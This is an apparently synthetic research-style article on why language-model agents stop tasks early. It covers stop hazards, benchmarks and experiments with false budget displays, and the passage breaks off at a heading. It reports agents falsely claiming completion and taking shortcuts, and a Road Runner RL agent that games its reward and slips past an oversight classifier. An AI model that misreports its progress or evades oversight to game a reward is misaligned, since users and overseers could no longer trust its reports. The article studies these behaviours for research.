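# Experiments that separate reward-learned stopping from inherited or context-driven stopping in language models

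## How a language model comes to stop, and three possible causes

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model running inside a harness, a program that executes the commands the model writes, returns the results as new text, and manages how much of the earlier text remains available to the model. Agents now work for hours at a stretch, but they sometimes stop before finishing the task, with plenty of time or tokens left.

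There are three main explanations for why a language model stops. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts weighted by a score, may have rewarded stopping. The model may have copied its endings from the text it learned from. Or something in the run may trigger the ending, such as the text growing very long or a message warning that the budget is nearly gone. Each cause calls for a different remedy (a new reward, new examples, or a different message), but a run's transcript usually doesn't show which one applies, because all three can produce the same cheerful closing summary.

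### How a run ends

A stop event is the point at which the model itself ends its work. It almost always involves a stop token, a special vocabulary entry that makes the surrounding software quit generating. The stop token ends the reply in a plain chat, but only one turn in an agent run. If that turn contains a command, the harness executes it and gives the model another turn. If there is no command, many harnesses treat the text as the final answer and close the run. Other harnesses supply a finish tool and close the run only when the model calls it. Either way, the ending spans many tokens. A model that has begun writing "In summary, the pipeline now works" has more or less stopped already, even if the stop token arrives eighty tokens later.

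In truncation, by contrast, a token, step or time limit ends the run from outside. This difference is easy to lose in the data. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026), which describes a way to train one model on the predictions of another with a different vocabulary, explicitly counts a response as truncated if it reaches the length limit without a stop token. The software then adds no stop token when it converts the text for the other model. Without such a rule, a truncated response would look complete, and a model could learn an ending that no model produced.

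An early stop is a stop event with required work undone and usable budget left. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 17 models on 46 long terminal tasks under a 90-minute budget and sorted the failures into timeouts, voluntary exits and harness failures. Most were timeouts, and 19 percent were voluntary exits. On one task, seven different models quit with 80 to 87 percent of the credit earned and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute such exits to overconfidence and weak self-checking, which may well describe the mistake correctly but doesn't explain how the models came to make it.

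### A choice at every token

Write $x$ for the prompt, $g_t$ for everything the model has generated before step $t$, $V$ for the ordinary vocabulary and EOS (end of sequence) for the stop token. At each step the model assigns a probability $q(z \mid g_t, x)$ to every $z$ in $V$ and to EOS, and the software draws one. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that this single draw is equivalent to two draws in sequence, the first for whether to stop and the second, if the text goes on, for which token $v$ to write:

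$$P(\text{stop} \mid g_t, x) = q(\text{EOS} \mid g_t, x)$$

$$P(v \mid g_t, x, \text{continue}) = \frac{q(v \mid g_t, x)}{1 - q(\text{EOS} \mid g_t, x)}$$

The proof is a line of multiplication. The chance of continuing is $1 - q(\text{EOS} \mid g_t, x)$; multiply it by the fraction above and $q(v \mid g_t, x)$ comes back. If the stop token has probability 0.2 and the word "next" has 0.4, the two-step version continues with probability 0.8 and then picks "next" with probability 0.5, which makes 0.4 again. Since this holds at every step and after every history, whole texts keep their probabilities too. (The theorem is about probabilities. A network need not compute the stop first, or separately, for it to hold.)

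The first of the two quantities is the stop hazard, the probability of stopping at a step given that the run has lasted until then. It can also be defined per turn, and small hazards add up. An agent with a constant 1 percent chance of ending its work on any turn would stop within the first ten turns in about one run in ten. The average run in Li and colleagues' benchmark lasted 239 turns, and the chance that this agent would still be working after that many is $0.99^{239}$, or about 9 percent. Real hazards aren't constant, and the interesting question is what makes them rise.

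Cheng and colleagues define $q$ under the sampling settings in use, and some settings drop unlikely tokens, which reduces a small chance of stopping to zero. Some models also have several stop tokens. Kimi-K2.7-Code, a coding model from Moonshot AI, has two, according to *Beyond Token Alignment*, and Z.ai's GLM-Z1 also halts at the markers that open a user's turn or a tool's result. The chance of a halt is then the sum of the probabilities of all the stop tokens, though a halt at the tool-result marker passes control to a tool and doesn't end the work. Where a limit $T_{\max}$ applies, an observer sees only $\min(N, T_{\max})$, where $N$ is the step at which the model would have stopped. A truncated run shows only that the model had not stopped by step $T_{\max}$.

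### What each training stage could contribute

The hazard results from training, which happens in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at the end of each stage) are public.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text such as web pages, scientific papers and code, and it can learn where each kind of document tends to end. Midtraining continues on a smaller, richer mixture, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in that mixture, so the model can start learning how answers end before any official instruction tuning. A long-context phase then completes the base model. Its documents run to tens of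 thousands of tokens, which might instead teach the model that text can go on for a very long time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses, including their length and how they end. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses, so if the better ones tend to be longer or shorter, the hazard can shift accordingly. Length was a problem for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, where the preferred response was more than 500 tokens longer than the other in a fifth of the unfiltered pairs. Ettinger and colleagues limited the gap to 100 tokens in the chat data, and the model's responses became substantially shorter. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) samples the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, including their stop tokens. A cap on response length (8,000 tokens for the smaller Instruct model,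 16,000 for the larger) can add pressure to finish within the limit.

Not every model passes through all of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by RL straight from the base model. Even that variant inherits something from that model's training. When they ran RL from two early midtrained models, response length stagnated in the one whose midtraining mixture had too little reasoning data, so the effect of RL on length depended on the text used in earlier training.

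### The end of a document and the end of a turn

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model continues its text until it emits the end-of-sequence token or runs out of context. All later training stages use a chat template, a format that wraps each message in markers, and the token that ends a reply can be the template's end-of-message marker. The model learns the probabilities of these two tokens from different training data.

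*Gemma* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from Google, describes control tokens reserved for marking speakers and turns in instruction tuning. The *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a vocabulary that included the markers of five chat formats before any instruction tuning, plus 49 blank slots for later use. If a marker never occurs in the pretraining text, pretraining can only lower its probability.

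A base model has rarely seen an end-of-turn token in training, so its failure to emit one isn't evidence that it tends to keep going. Any tendency it has to stop shows in the probability of its end-of-document token, whereas a chat model's end-of-turn probability comes mostly from SFT, DPO and RL. This distinction is less clear in some model families. GLM-Z1 ends its replies with an end-of-text token, and if the same token separated documents in pretraining, as its name suggests, its probability reflects both pretraining and later training. Putting the base model into the chat format doesn't make the comparison fair, because the format is unfamiliar to it. Ettinger and colleagues found that plain prompts greatly outperformed the usual chat templates when they trained from the base model, since its midtraining data had left out most special formatting.

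### The three causes

Inherited stopping is stopping copied from the lengths and endings of pretraining text or supervised examples. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides an unusually clean case. It asked eight models, leading ones at the time, for articles of up to 30,000 words, and each model's longest output was around 2,000 words. To test whether the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data caused this limit, the paper trained three versions of one base model, GLM-4-9B, on a set of 180,000 examples after removing responses longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The strictest filter removed 28 percent of the data, which slightly confounds comparisons with that version. But the other two training sets kept 98 and 99.9 percent of the examples, so they differed by only about 2 percent of the data, and the maximum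 length still doubled. These limits appeared even though the base model had seen far longer texts in pretraining.

The 2,000-word figure is now out of date, although most models in *WritingBench* (2025) still reached their limit at about 3,000 tokens. Both figures are for single replies. An agent trained on short example runs might plausibly quit long ones for the same reason, but Bai and colleagues did not test this.

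Stopping is reward-learned if it became more likely because RL rewarded trajectories containing it. For example, a coding agent might score one point if the visible tests pass when it finishes, and nothing if time runs out first. Stopping as soon as those tests pass is then a good policy, even if half the specification is unimplemented.

Context-driven stopping is stopping triggered by something in the context during the run, such as its length or a budget notice. For example, an agent is told that 30,000 tokens remain, which is enough to finish the work, but it writes its summary when it would have carried on without the message. The label is useful only when the hazard rises with something unrelated to whether the work is done, while there is still budget to do it. Without that restriction it would cover every stop, because the hazard is always conditional on $g_t$, and would include an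 agent that rightly stops because all its tests pass.

### Why the question is new

RL agents learned to end things for profit well before anyone built an agent out of a language model. Road Runner is an Atari game in which a bird earns points by eating seed while a coyote chases it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe a trick that RL agents discover in it. By dying at a precise time on Level 1, the agent gets to repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. (The death costs a life. It doesn't end the game.)

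Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent every death on Level 1. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked its fatal moves, and then a classifier trained to imitate the person took over. Deaths stayed rare until about 16 million frames in, when the agent found that it could move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier failed to recognise this position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to what it would have been without oversight.

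The agent must have learned that habit from the reward, because it started from scratch, with no recordings of other players to imitate. Incompetence can explain why a beginner dies often, but not why an agent keeps dying on cue and finds a new way to do it when someone blocks the old one. A language model has already learned many kinds of endings before RL starts, including sign-offs, conclusions, closing summaries and the final lines of code files. If it then stops early, the fact that RL would have rewarded this is only weak evidence that RL caused it.

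### Trigger and history

Road Runner also shows that a stop has both a trigger and a history. Something on the screen triggered the agent's move to die, and past rewards had taught it to make that move when it saw that screen. "Context-driven" refers to a trigger during the run, while "reward-learned" and "inherited" refer to a history, so a single stop can be both context-driven and reward-learned. Suppose the RL runs include a budget notice, and runs that wrap up promptly after the notice score better than runs that hit the limit. RL will then teach the model to wrap up when the notice appears. If a harness then gives the notice far too early, the model will stop with hours of work undone.

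Supervised training may also be able to build a trigger. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks on strings of nested brackets, some with an end token after every training string and some without. Both kinds closed brackets perfectly at the training lengths. On strings ten times longer, the networks trained with the end token scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a measure of correct closing, while the others scored between 0.86 and 0.98. The hidden states of the networks trained with the end token were spread out by position in the string. Newman and colleagues explain that networks must track length to predict where strings end.

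The networks in that experiment were trained without reward, so imitation alone was enough for them to track length in the components that predict the end. This doesn't show that length caused them to stop. The networks also had only a single layer and a few dozen units, so their internals are weak evidence about those of a current model.

If the hazard jumps when an experimenter adds a budget notice, the notice is therefore a trigger. The model could have learned this reaction from RL, from SFT examples in which the writer wrapped up after a similar notice, or from both. A jump in the hazard between the checkpoints before and after RL suggests that RL changed the behaviour, but doesn't show what in the run triggers it.

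## Measuring an early stop

To count early stops, an experimenter needs four facts about each run that a pass rate doesn't include: how much of the required work the model did, how much of its allowance it left unused, how the run ended, and whether the model claimed to have finished.

Some runs are easy to classify as early stops. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated business work, describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to take 81 pages through review and publication. The model submitted a final answer after completing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When the harness prompted it to confirm that it wanted to end the whole task, it submitted again.

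Most runs are less clear than that. A program that inspects the final files or database should measure the share of work done, because the transcript is the model's own account of its progress. The result also depends on the unit of work. In the research tasks of *SkillHorizon*, the unit is a completed review round, and the smallest tasks have only three. A run of one of these smallest tasks has done either nothing or at least a third, so "less than a quarter done" means that it completed no rounds. The unused allowance has to be measured in whichever resource would run out first, since an agent with half its tool calls but only one minute left doesn't have half its allowance.

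Two early stops can get the same score but differ in what the model claims to have finished. If an agent stops after 11 of 81 pages, it has given up knowingly if it reports 70 outstanding, but has misjudged its progress if it reports all 81 done. The instructions in *SkillHorizon* tell the model it may end a task "whether complete or incomplete" and ask it to say accurately what remains, so an early stop under them need not involve a mistake about progress.

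### The stop hazard

An experimenter can estimate the stop hazard by counting runs. If $n_t$ runs are still going at the start of step $t$ and $d_t$ of them stop at that step, the estimate is

$$\hat h(t) = \frac{d_t}{n_t}$$

and, if nothing else can end a run, the share still going after step $T$ is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr).$$

Over a long run, a small difference in the hazard makes a large difference in how many runs are still going. With a constant hazard of 1 percent per step, $0.99^{200}$ or about 13 percent of runs last beyond 200 steps, compared with about 55 percent at a hazard of 0.3 percent. In the first ten steps, only about 10 percent and 3 percent of runs would stop, and an experimenter who watched only those steps would need a few hundred runs to be confident of the difference.

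The curve also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose that half the tasks have a constant hazard of 2 percent and the other half 0.2 percent. The pooled hazard starts at 1.1 percent and falls to about 0.25 percent by step 200, because nearly all the runs on the first kind of task have stopped by then. Agents would seem to become more persistent over time, although no agent did. The hazard should therefore be estimated within tasks, or at least within groups of similar tasks.

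A related mistake is to group runs by an event that only happens late in a run. Liu and colleagues compared runs in which the harness compacted the context (replaced older text with a summary) with runs in which it never did. The compacted runs completed 71.3 percent of their goals and the others 37.0 percent. But the compacted runs averaged 1,159 tool calls and the others 303, and an agent that stops at call 50 never reaches the length at which compaction starts. Liu and colleagues say that this comparison doesn't show a benefit of compaction. A fairer test would compare the hazards of runs that had all reached the same step, from that step onward.

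### Endings that compete with stopping

An agent can only quit at step 200 if it gets to step 200. If it crashes at step 20, or starts repeating one command forever, nobody finds out when it would have stopped. Statisticians call such endings competing risks. With them, the share of runs that stop by step $T$ is

$$F(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S(t-1)\, h_{\text{stop}}(t)$$

where $S(t-1)$ is now the chance of having escaped every kind of ending up to that point.

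Two models can have the same stop hazard but different raw early-stop rates if one crashes more often. Suppose both have a stop hazard of 0.3 percent per step. If one never crashes, about 45 percent of its runs stop within 200 steps. If the other also has a 2 percent chance of crashing at each step, only about 13 percent of its runs end in a stop. The raw early-stop rate makes the crashing model look more than three times as persistent.

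*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 tasks, each with an empty folder and a specification for a complete Python library they had to write. The specifications averaged 18,800 tokens. The benchmark counts an early stop when the agent calls the finish tool in fewer than 100 turns, and a non-finish when it never calls the tool. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking stopped early on 49.0 percent of tasks and never called the tool on 46.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 stopped early on 13.4 percent and never called the tool on 84.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stopped early on 0 percent and never called the tool on 1.9 percent.

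When GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking declared themselves finished at all, they were about equally quick to do it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking called the finish tool on 56 tasks, 51 of them before turn 100, and GPT-5 called it on about 16, about 14 of them before turn 100. The percentages make GPT-5 look far less prone to early stopping because it rarely called the tool. It tended instead to halt and ask the user whether to go on, and there was no user. The non-finish rate combines these halts with timeouts, although halting to ask is a stop event and a timeout is a truncation.

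The cut-off at 100 turns causes trouble of its own, because it takes no account of the work. An agent that builds a small library correctly in 60 turns counts as an early stopper, and one that abandons a large library at turn 101 doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 180.7 turns, so the cut-off hardly touches it. Yet it called the finish tool on 98 percent of tasks, its libraries passed 37.0 percent of their tests on average, and only five of them passed every test. By a definition based on work done, many of those runs might be early stops too. (They might also be complete but wrong. Test results alone can't say which.)

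Loops can make it impossible to measure stopping. *NL2Repo-Bench* ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a different harness from the other models because it kept getting stuck in loops in the usual one. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but any difference in stopping between Gemini and the other models could come from the harness as well as the model.

The usual way to handle crashed runs is to estimate the stop hazard at each step from the runs still going, removing each crashed run from the count when it crashes. This assumes that the crashed runs would otherwise have stopped at the same rate as the remaining runs, which may well be false. If crashes are most common on hard tasks, where the agent would also have been most likely to quit, the estimated hazard will be too low.

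Time limits work in the same way. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li and colleagues count 660 unresolved runs, of which 518 ran out of time and 124 were voluntary exits. (The counts don't quite add up, because 17 models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, and subtracting the 50 that passed should leave 732.) The 518 timeouts show only that the agents hadn't stopped before the limit.

A limit in minutes also gives some models more chances to stop than others. In that benchmark, GLM 5.1 averaged 120 turns per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 321, in similar amounts of time. If both models had the same stopping hazard of 0.1 percent per turn, about 11 percent of GLM 5.1's runs would stop within 120 turns, and about 27 percent of DeepSeek V4 Pro's would stop within 321. The faster agent would look more inclined to quit because it had made more decisions.

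Partial credit varied widely among the 124 voluntary exits. The model had earned at least three quarters of the credit in only 14 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 out of 1 when it exited, and its coding successor, Kimi K2.7 Code, averaged 0.51. Li and colleagues blame poor self-checking, which fits the nearly finished runs better than the ones that had barely started.

### Longer tasks and earlier stops

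Timeouts have little effect on the results in *SkillHorizon*, because its allowance of tool calls is generous. Liu and colleagues ran five models on 1,050 tasks each, in seven simulated businesses. They sorted the tasks into five bands by the number of tokens that a scripted reference solution exchanged with its tools. The lowest band covered tasks of up to 64K tokens, and the highest covered those between 512K and 1M. Each run was allowed as many tool calls as the reference solution made, plus half the number of its business operations. Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed because they used up this allowance.

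They then looked at answers that a model chose to submit but that failed the final checks. They counted such an answer as a low-progress stop if the model had completed less than 25 percent of the goals and had more than 50 percent of its allowance left.

| Workload | Failed final answers with both measurements | Low-progress stops | Share of those answers | Share of all 1,050 assigned runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
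| 64K | 206 | 5 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 128K | 406 | 21 | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 256K | 518 | 79 | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 512K | 609 | 191 | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 1M | 706 | 381 | 54.0% | 36.3% |

On the largest tasks, if an agent submitted an answer that failed, there was a 54.0 percent chance that it had stopped with little done and plenty of allowance left. Across all assigned tasks of that size, the chance of such a failure was 36.3 percent. The second figure is safer for comparing workloads, since the number of failures rises with the workload. It is slightly too low, because Liu and colleagues could not measure 36 of the 742 failed answers in that band and counted none of them as low-progress stops.

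The result doesn't depend much on the cutoff for an early stop. Requiring 40 percent of the allowance to be left gives 58.9 percent on the largest tasks, and requiring 60 percent gives 47.5 percent. The figure for the smallest tasks stays at 2.4 percent in both cases.

The published rise might only mean that larger tasks contain more steps, not that agents become more likely to stop at each step. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent per tool call would look much like that rise. About 5 percent of runs would stop in the first quarter of a 200-call task (50 calls), and about 53 percent would stop in the first quarter of a 3,000-call task (750 calls).

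The counts suggest that a constant hazard is not the full explanation. Under a constant hazard, the number of low-progress stops can grow no faster than the window in which they can occur. From the smallest tasks to the largest, the reference solutions grew by roughly 10 to 22 times in business operations, depending on the business, while low-progress stops grew 76-fold, from 5 to 381. Five is a small count, and agents that struggle on the larger tasks also spend longer below the 25 percent line, which widens the window. Still, a constant hazard is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

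The stops were also very unevenly spread across models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol account for about 244 of the 381. When Gemini failed on the largest tasks, it left a median of 96.1 percent of its allowance unused, compared with 18.1 percent on the smallest. The 4 percent it used on the largest tasks is very roughly 40 to 300 tool calls, while the smallest tasks take 73 to 300 business operations to complete. Gemini seems to have abandoned the large tasks at about the point where a small one would have been finished.

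The model could have stopped early out of a habit of working for a certain length of time, or because it saw how large the task was and gave up after a token effort. Liu and colleagues' figures fit either explanation. The hazard at each step, which they don't report, would help to choose between them. A habit should produce a peak in the hazard at a certain number of calls, while giving up because of the task's size should produce stops from the very beginning.

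### Quitting or inability

An agent might also stop because it has run out of things it knows how to do. The forced-continuation test checks for this by refusing the stop:

1. When the model ends its work, the harness saves a copy of the files and database and scores them, but keeps the run open.
2. The harness sends a fixed message, such as "Please continue working on the task", and leaves the remaining budget as it was.
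3. If the model stops again, the harness repeats the message, up to a limit chosen in advance.
4. The experimenter scores the final state and compares it with the saved copy.

If the agent completes much of the missing work when told to continue, it was able to do that work and had stopped early. Failure is harder to interpret. The agent may lack the ability, or it may fail because its context now contains a closing summary followed by a demand for more, which may be unlike anything in its training. If the agent only replies with another closing summary, it hasn't attempted the work, so the reply doesn't show whether it could do it.

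The harness should send the same neutral message after finished and unfinished runs, because a more specific message can help the model. "You have not finished" tells it something it may not have known, and "the invoices are missing" identifies what it still has to do. Sending the message after finished runs also lets experimenters measure how often an agent that had finished correctly goes on to break something.

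The confirmation prompt in *SkillHorizon* is a mild form of this. It asks the model whether it is sure, and the model can either confirm or carry on. If the model makes another tool call, its next final answer needs a new confirmation. This filters out accidental endings, such as a progress update sent in the wrong format. But it accepts the second answer, so it can't show what the agent would have achieved if it had gone on.

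Supplying the missing knowledge is another way to test whether an agent stopped because it was unable to continue. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) did this in *BABA-Bench* with 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer pays and ordering a walker. The agent has to discover most of the people and facts it needs along the way. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, with a limit of 150 actions. Of the 1,974 runs, 1,053 ended with required outcomes unmet. In 744 of these, the agent ended the run by calling the finish tool, and 219 reached the limit. Only 3 percent of the early finishes contained no operation, so the agents had nearly always started the work.

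A model's frequent early stops can look habitual even if it finishes most runs when given a working route. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash left 87 of its 141 runs incomplete, and all 87 ended before the limit. Vasudevan and colleagues then gave it a sequence of steps for each case that a program had confirmed would work. The share of runs in which it reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent, so at most 12 of the 141 runs were incomplete. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, the share rose from 44.0 to 97.2 percent.

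Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that these two models mainly struggle to find the route, and the result does count against any fixed reluctance to work through a whole case. But the route also serves as a checklist, so a model that would have declared the case finished too soon can see that four steps remain. A forced-continuation test on the same cases would separate these explanations, because refusing the model's attempt to stop makes it continue without showing it what to do next. If refusal alone raised Gemini's completion rate nearly as much as the route did, the obstacle would have been the decision to stop.

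The models' closing summaries suggest that some runs stopped early because the model wrongly judged the task complete. Vasudevan and colleagues had two reviewers label each summary without seeing which model wrote it or how the run scored. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had not reached every outcome. Those 233 runs were about a fifth of all incomplete runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right 88 percent of the time when it clearly claimed completion, compared with 30 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

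These labels are shaky because the two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Other reviewers settled the disputes. Vasudevan and colleagues excluded from the count the third of summaries that mixed finished and unfinished work. It would be easier to have the model answer yes or no for each requirement in the finish tool, but the list would remind it of work it had forgotten.

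### Why no rate identifies a cause

Any of the three proposed causes could produce the rise in early stops on larger tasks in *SkillHorizon*: RL that rewarded finishing within a few hundred calls, supervised examples of about that length, or a trigger in the growing context or in the tool budget, which the harness gives the model at the start. The workload bands change task size, run length and stated budget together, so comparing bands can't show which cause is responsible.

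Comparing models doesn't help much either, because they differ in their pretraining text, supervised examples and rewards. The closest to a controlled comparison in these benchmarks is between two versions of Qwen3-235B in *NL2Repo-Bench*, where the Instruct version averaged 212.9 turns and the Thinking version 70.2. The two share a name and a size, so the gap probably comes from their later training, but the cause could be the supervised examples, the RL or both. *NL2Repo-Bench* hypothesizes that the Thinking version's reasoning leads it to conclude wrongly that its code works. This again describes the mistake without explaining its origin, and reasoning traces are hard to judge.

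A stopping rate depends on the model's context as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted far fewer failed answers when Liu and colleagues ran it on the same finance tasks in a different harness. In *BABA-Bench* the prompt always shows how many actions remain, so there are no runs without that display for comparison. An experiment to find what causes stopping has to change one possible cause while holding the others fixed. The context is the easiest to change because changing it requires no access to the weights.

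## Varying context size and what the model is told about its budget

As an agent works, its context grows, the room left in the window shrinks, any budget display counts down, and less work remains. Any of these could cause it to stop. An experimenter who controls only the prompt and the harness can still separate them by continuing the same half-finished run under different conditions.

### Four things to vary

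The factors are the number of tokens already in the context, $U$; the true window size, $W$; the number of tokens the budget display shows as remaining, $D$; and the number of tokens needed to finish the work, $R$. The display can be absent, true, falsely low or falsely high. A full factorial design tests every combination, so two levels each of $U$, $W$ and $R$ and four displays make 32 conditions. A few comparisons between these conditions provide most of the information.

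The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent, and save one of its runs partway through, including the context, files and database. This saved run is a shared prefix, which every condition will continue.
2. Continue it many times with no display, and record how many tokens the successful continuations use. A high percentile of that distribution is a cautious estimate of $R$.
3. Prepare one version of the saved run for each condition.
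4. Continue each version many times, recording when the model stops, how much work it has done, and whether anything else ended the run.
5. Compare the stop hazards within each saved run, then average over many saved runs from different tasks.

An experimenter needs about 200 continuations per condition to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share that stop early, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The continuations should come from many saved runs, because results from a single run would apply only to that run.

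Take an agent that has used 100,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window and needs about 30,000 more to finish. The useful comparisons are these:

| Comparison | Held fixed | What a difference in the stop hazard points to |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or 100,000 tokens in context, no display | Work done, work remaining, ample room | Length, or something that comes with it |
| Window of 200,000 or 1,000,000, no display | All the text the model receives | A leak that reveals the window |
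| No display or a true display of 100,000 left | Context, window, work | The presence of a notice |
| True display of 100,000 or false display of 40,000 | Context, window, work | The displayed figure |
| True display of 100,000 or false display of 900,000 | Context, window, work | The displayed figure, in the other direction |
| 30,000 or 80,000 tokens of work left, false display of 40,000 | Context length, window, display | Whether the model weighs the figure against the work |

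The second comparison is a check on the experiment. A model's chance of stopping depends on the text it has received, which doesn't include the server's limit. A hidden limit can truncate a run, but it can't affect whether the model chooses to end it. If the chance of stopping changes with the limit anyway, either something in the text revealed the limit, such as a notice that the provider adds automatically, or the provider served the two configurations differently.

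An agent without a display may still have an estimate of its limit. It may have learned in training that runs tend to end at about 200,000 tokens, and it may be able to estimate roughly how long the current run is. In the first comparison, this would appear as an effect of length.

### Why lie to the model

With an honest display, the displayed budget $D$ equals the window size $W$ minus the tokens used $U$, or $D = W - U$. This figure falls only if the context grows or the window shrinks, so an experimenter using honest displays can't change what the model is told without also changing its situation. A small honest figure is also a good reason for the agent to wrap up. If the agent has 10,000 tokens left and needs 30,000, a tidy partial report is better than a truncated run.

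Showing the agent a false token budget is the clearest test of whether a believed limit or a real one ends the run, because the two then differ. Suppose 100,000 tokens remain, the work needs 30,000, and the display shows 40,000. The agent has enough tokens to finish by either figure. If it stops more often than it does with the true display, it is reacting to the displayed number, which neither limits it nor justifies stopping.

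If an agent has 80,000 tokens of work left and the display falsely shows 40,000 tokens of budget, cutting the job short is a sensible response to wrong information. An agent that stops more often only when the displayed budget is too small for the remaining work is comparing the two. If the hazard rises just as much with 30,000 tokens of work left, which would fit within the displayed budget, the agent is probably responding to low numbers as such.

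The opposite test is to overstate the remaining budget by telling the agent that it has 900,000 tokens left. This should mostly eliminate early stops if the agent was reacting to a dwindling budget, but make little difference if the long context itself triggers them. The context that actually remains must still be ample, or runs will hit a limit that the agent could not have anticipated.

A false budget notice can also fail because it conflicts with the rest of the context, as when it gives 160,000 tokens used but the agent has used only 100,000. It is safer to keep the used figure accurate and change the total, so that the notice gives 100,000 of 140,000 tokens used. Any earlier notices in the saved run need the same total, because a sudden loss of 60,000 tokens from the window could itself affect the agent's behavior.

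### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Something close to the falsely high condition occurred by accident in a product. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes moving its coding agent, Devin, to that Anthropic model. As the model neared its context limit, it began summarising its progress and hurrying to finish tasks. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to treat the window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

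Instructions to keep going helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Cognition also enabled a version of the model with a window of one million tokens but capped usage at 200,000, and writes that the model then behaved normally.

In terms of the factorial design, the workaround kept the usable context at 200,000 tokens and changed the advertised window. If the early endings disappeared over the same range of context lengths, length alone wasn't causing them. But this is a vendor's field report, and Cognition gives no count of early stops before or after the change, describes no control runs, and doesn't say whether the anti-stopping reminders stayed in the prompt. The evidence justifies running the experiment but only weakly supports any particular result.

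Cognition describes Sonnet 4.5 as aware of its context window. Anthropic designed the model this way and advertises that it tracks its available tokens in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which accompanied the model's launch. The tracking relies partly on ordinary messages. According to Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation, the company's servers insert the total budget into the system prompt and add an update after each tool call, stating for example that 35,000 of 200,000 tokens are used and 165,000 remain. Developers don't write these notices and can't turn them on or off, so tests of Sonnet 4.5 through that interface include a budget display even if the experimenter doesn't add one.

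An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Context windows* adds that the total shown to the model matches the window available to the request. If this was also true during the 2025 beta, Cognition's workaround raised the displayed total from 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens while Cognition still capped use at 200,000, so the display overstated the usable budget.

Cognition observed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise but wrong figures. This fits poorly with this account, because a model that receives an accurate count after every tool call could repeat it. Cognition doesn't explain how it obtained the estimates, so they might come from points between updates or from a setup in which the notices worked differently. The false-display comparison doesn't depend on resolving this, because it measures what the agent does rather than what it claims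 to know.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later confirmed that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it detected its context limit approaching. Anthropic added context resets to its harness to deal with this. A reset clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. In a separate account of harness design, Anthropic explains that compaction, which summarises earlier work, hadn't been enough on its own for Sonnet 4.5 because it doesn't give the agent a clean slate.

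Compaction shortens the context, as a reset does, so if early stopping survives compaction, the number of tokens in the window can't be the whole trigger. The agent may still see from the summary that it has been working for a long time. But a reset also supplies a list of next steps, which can keep an agent going by reminding it what is unfinished. A cleaner test would give the compacted agent and the fresh agent the same list at the same context length.

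When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone, and the company concluded that the resets had become unnecessary. The new model's training may not explain the change, because neither version of *Context windows* lists Opus 4.5 among the models that receive the automatic notices. If that was also true when Anthropic made the comparison, switching models also removed the notices from the context. Giving Opus 4.5 identical notices by hand would be an easy way to settle this.

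A change in the documentation may offer a second natural experiment. In October 2026 it listed Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 among the models that receive notices, but by late November it listed only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. If Anthropic withdrew the notices rather than just correcting the page, anyone with logs of Sonnet 5 doing the same tasks in both periods could compare its stopping with and without them. They would also need to check whether other changes to the service over those weeks could explain any difference.

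### A countdown that developers can set

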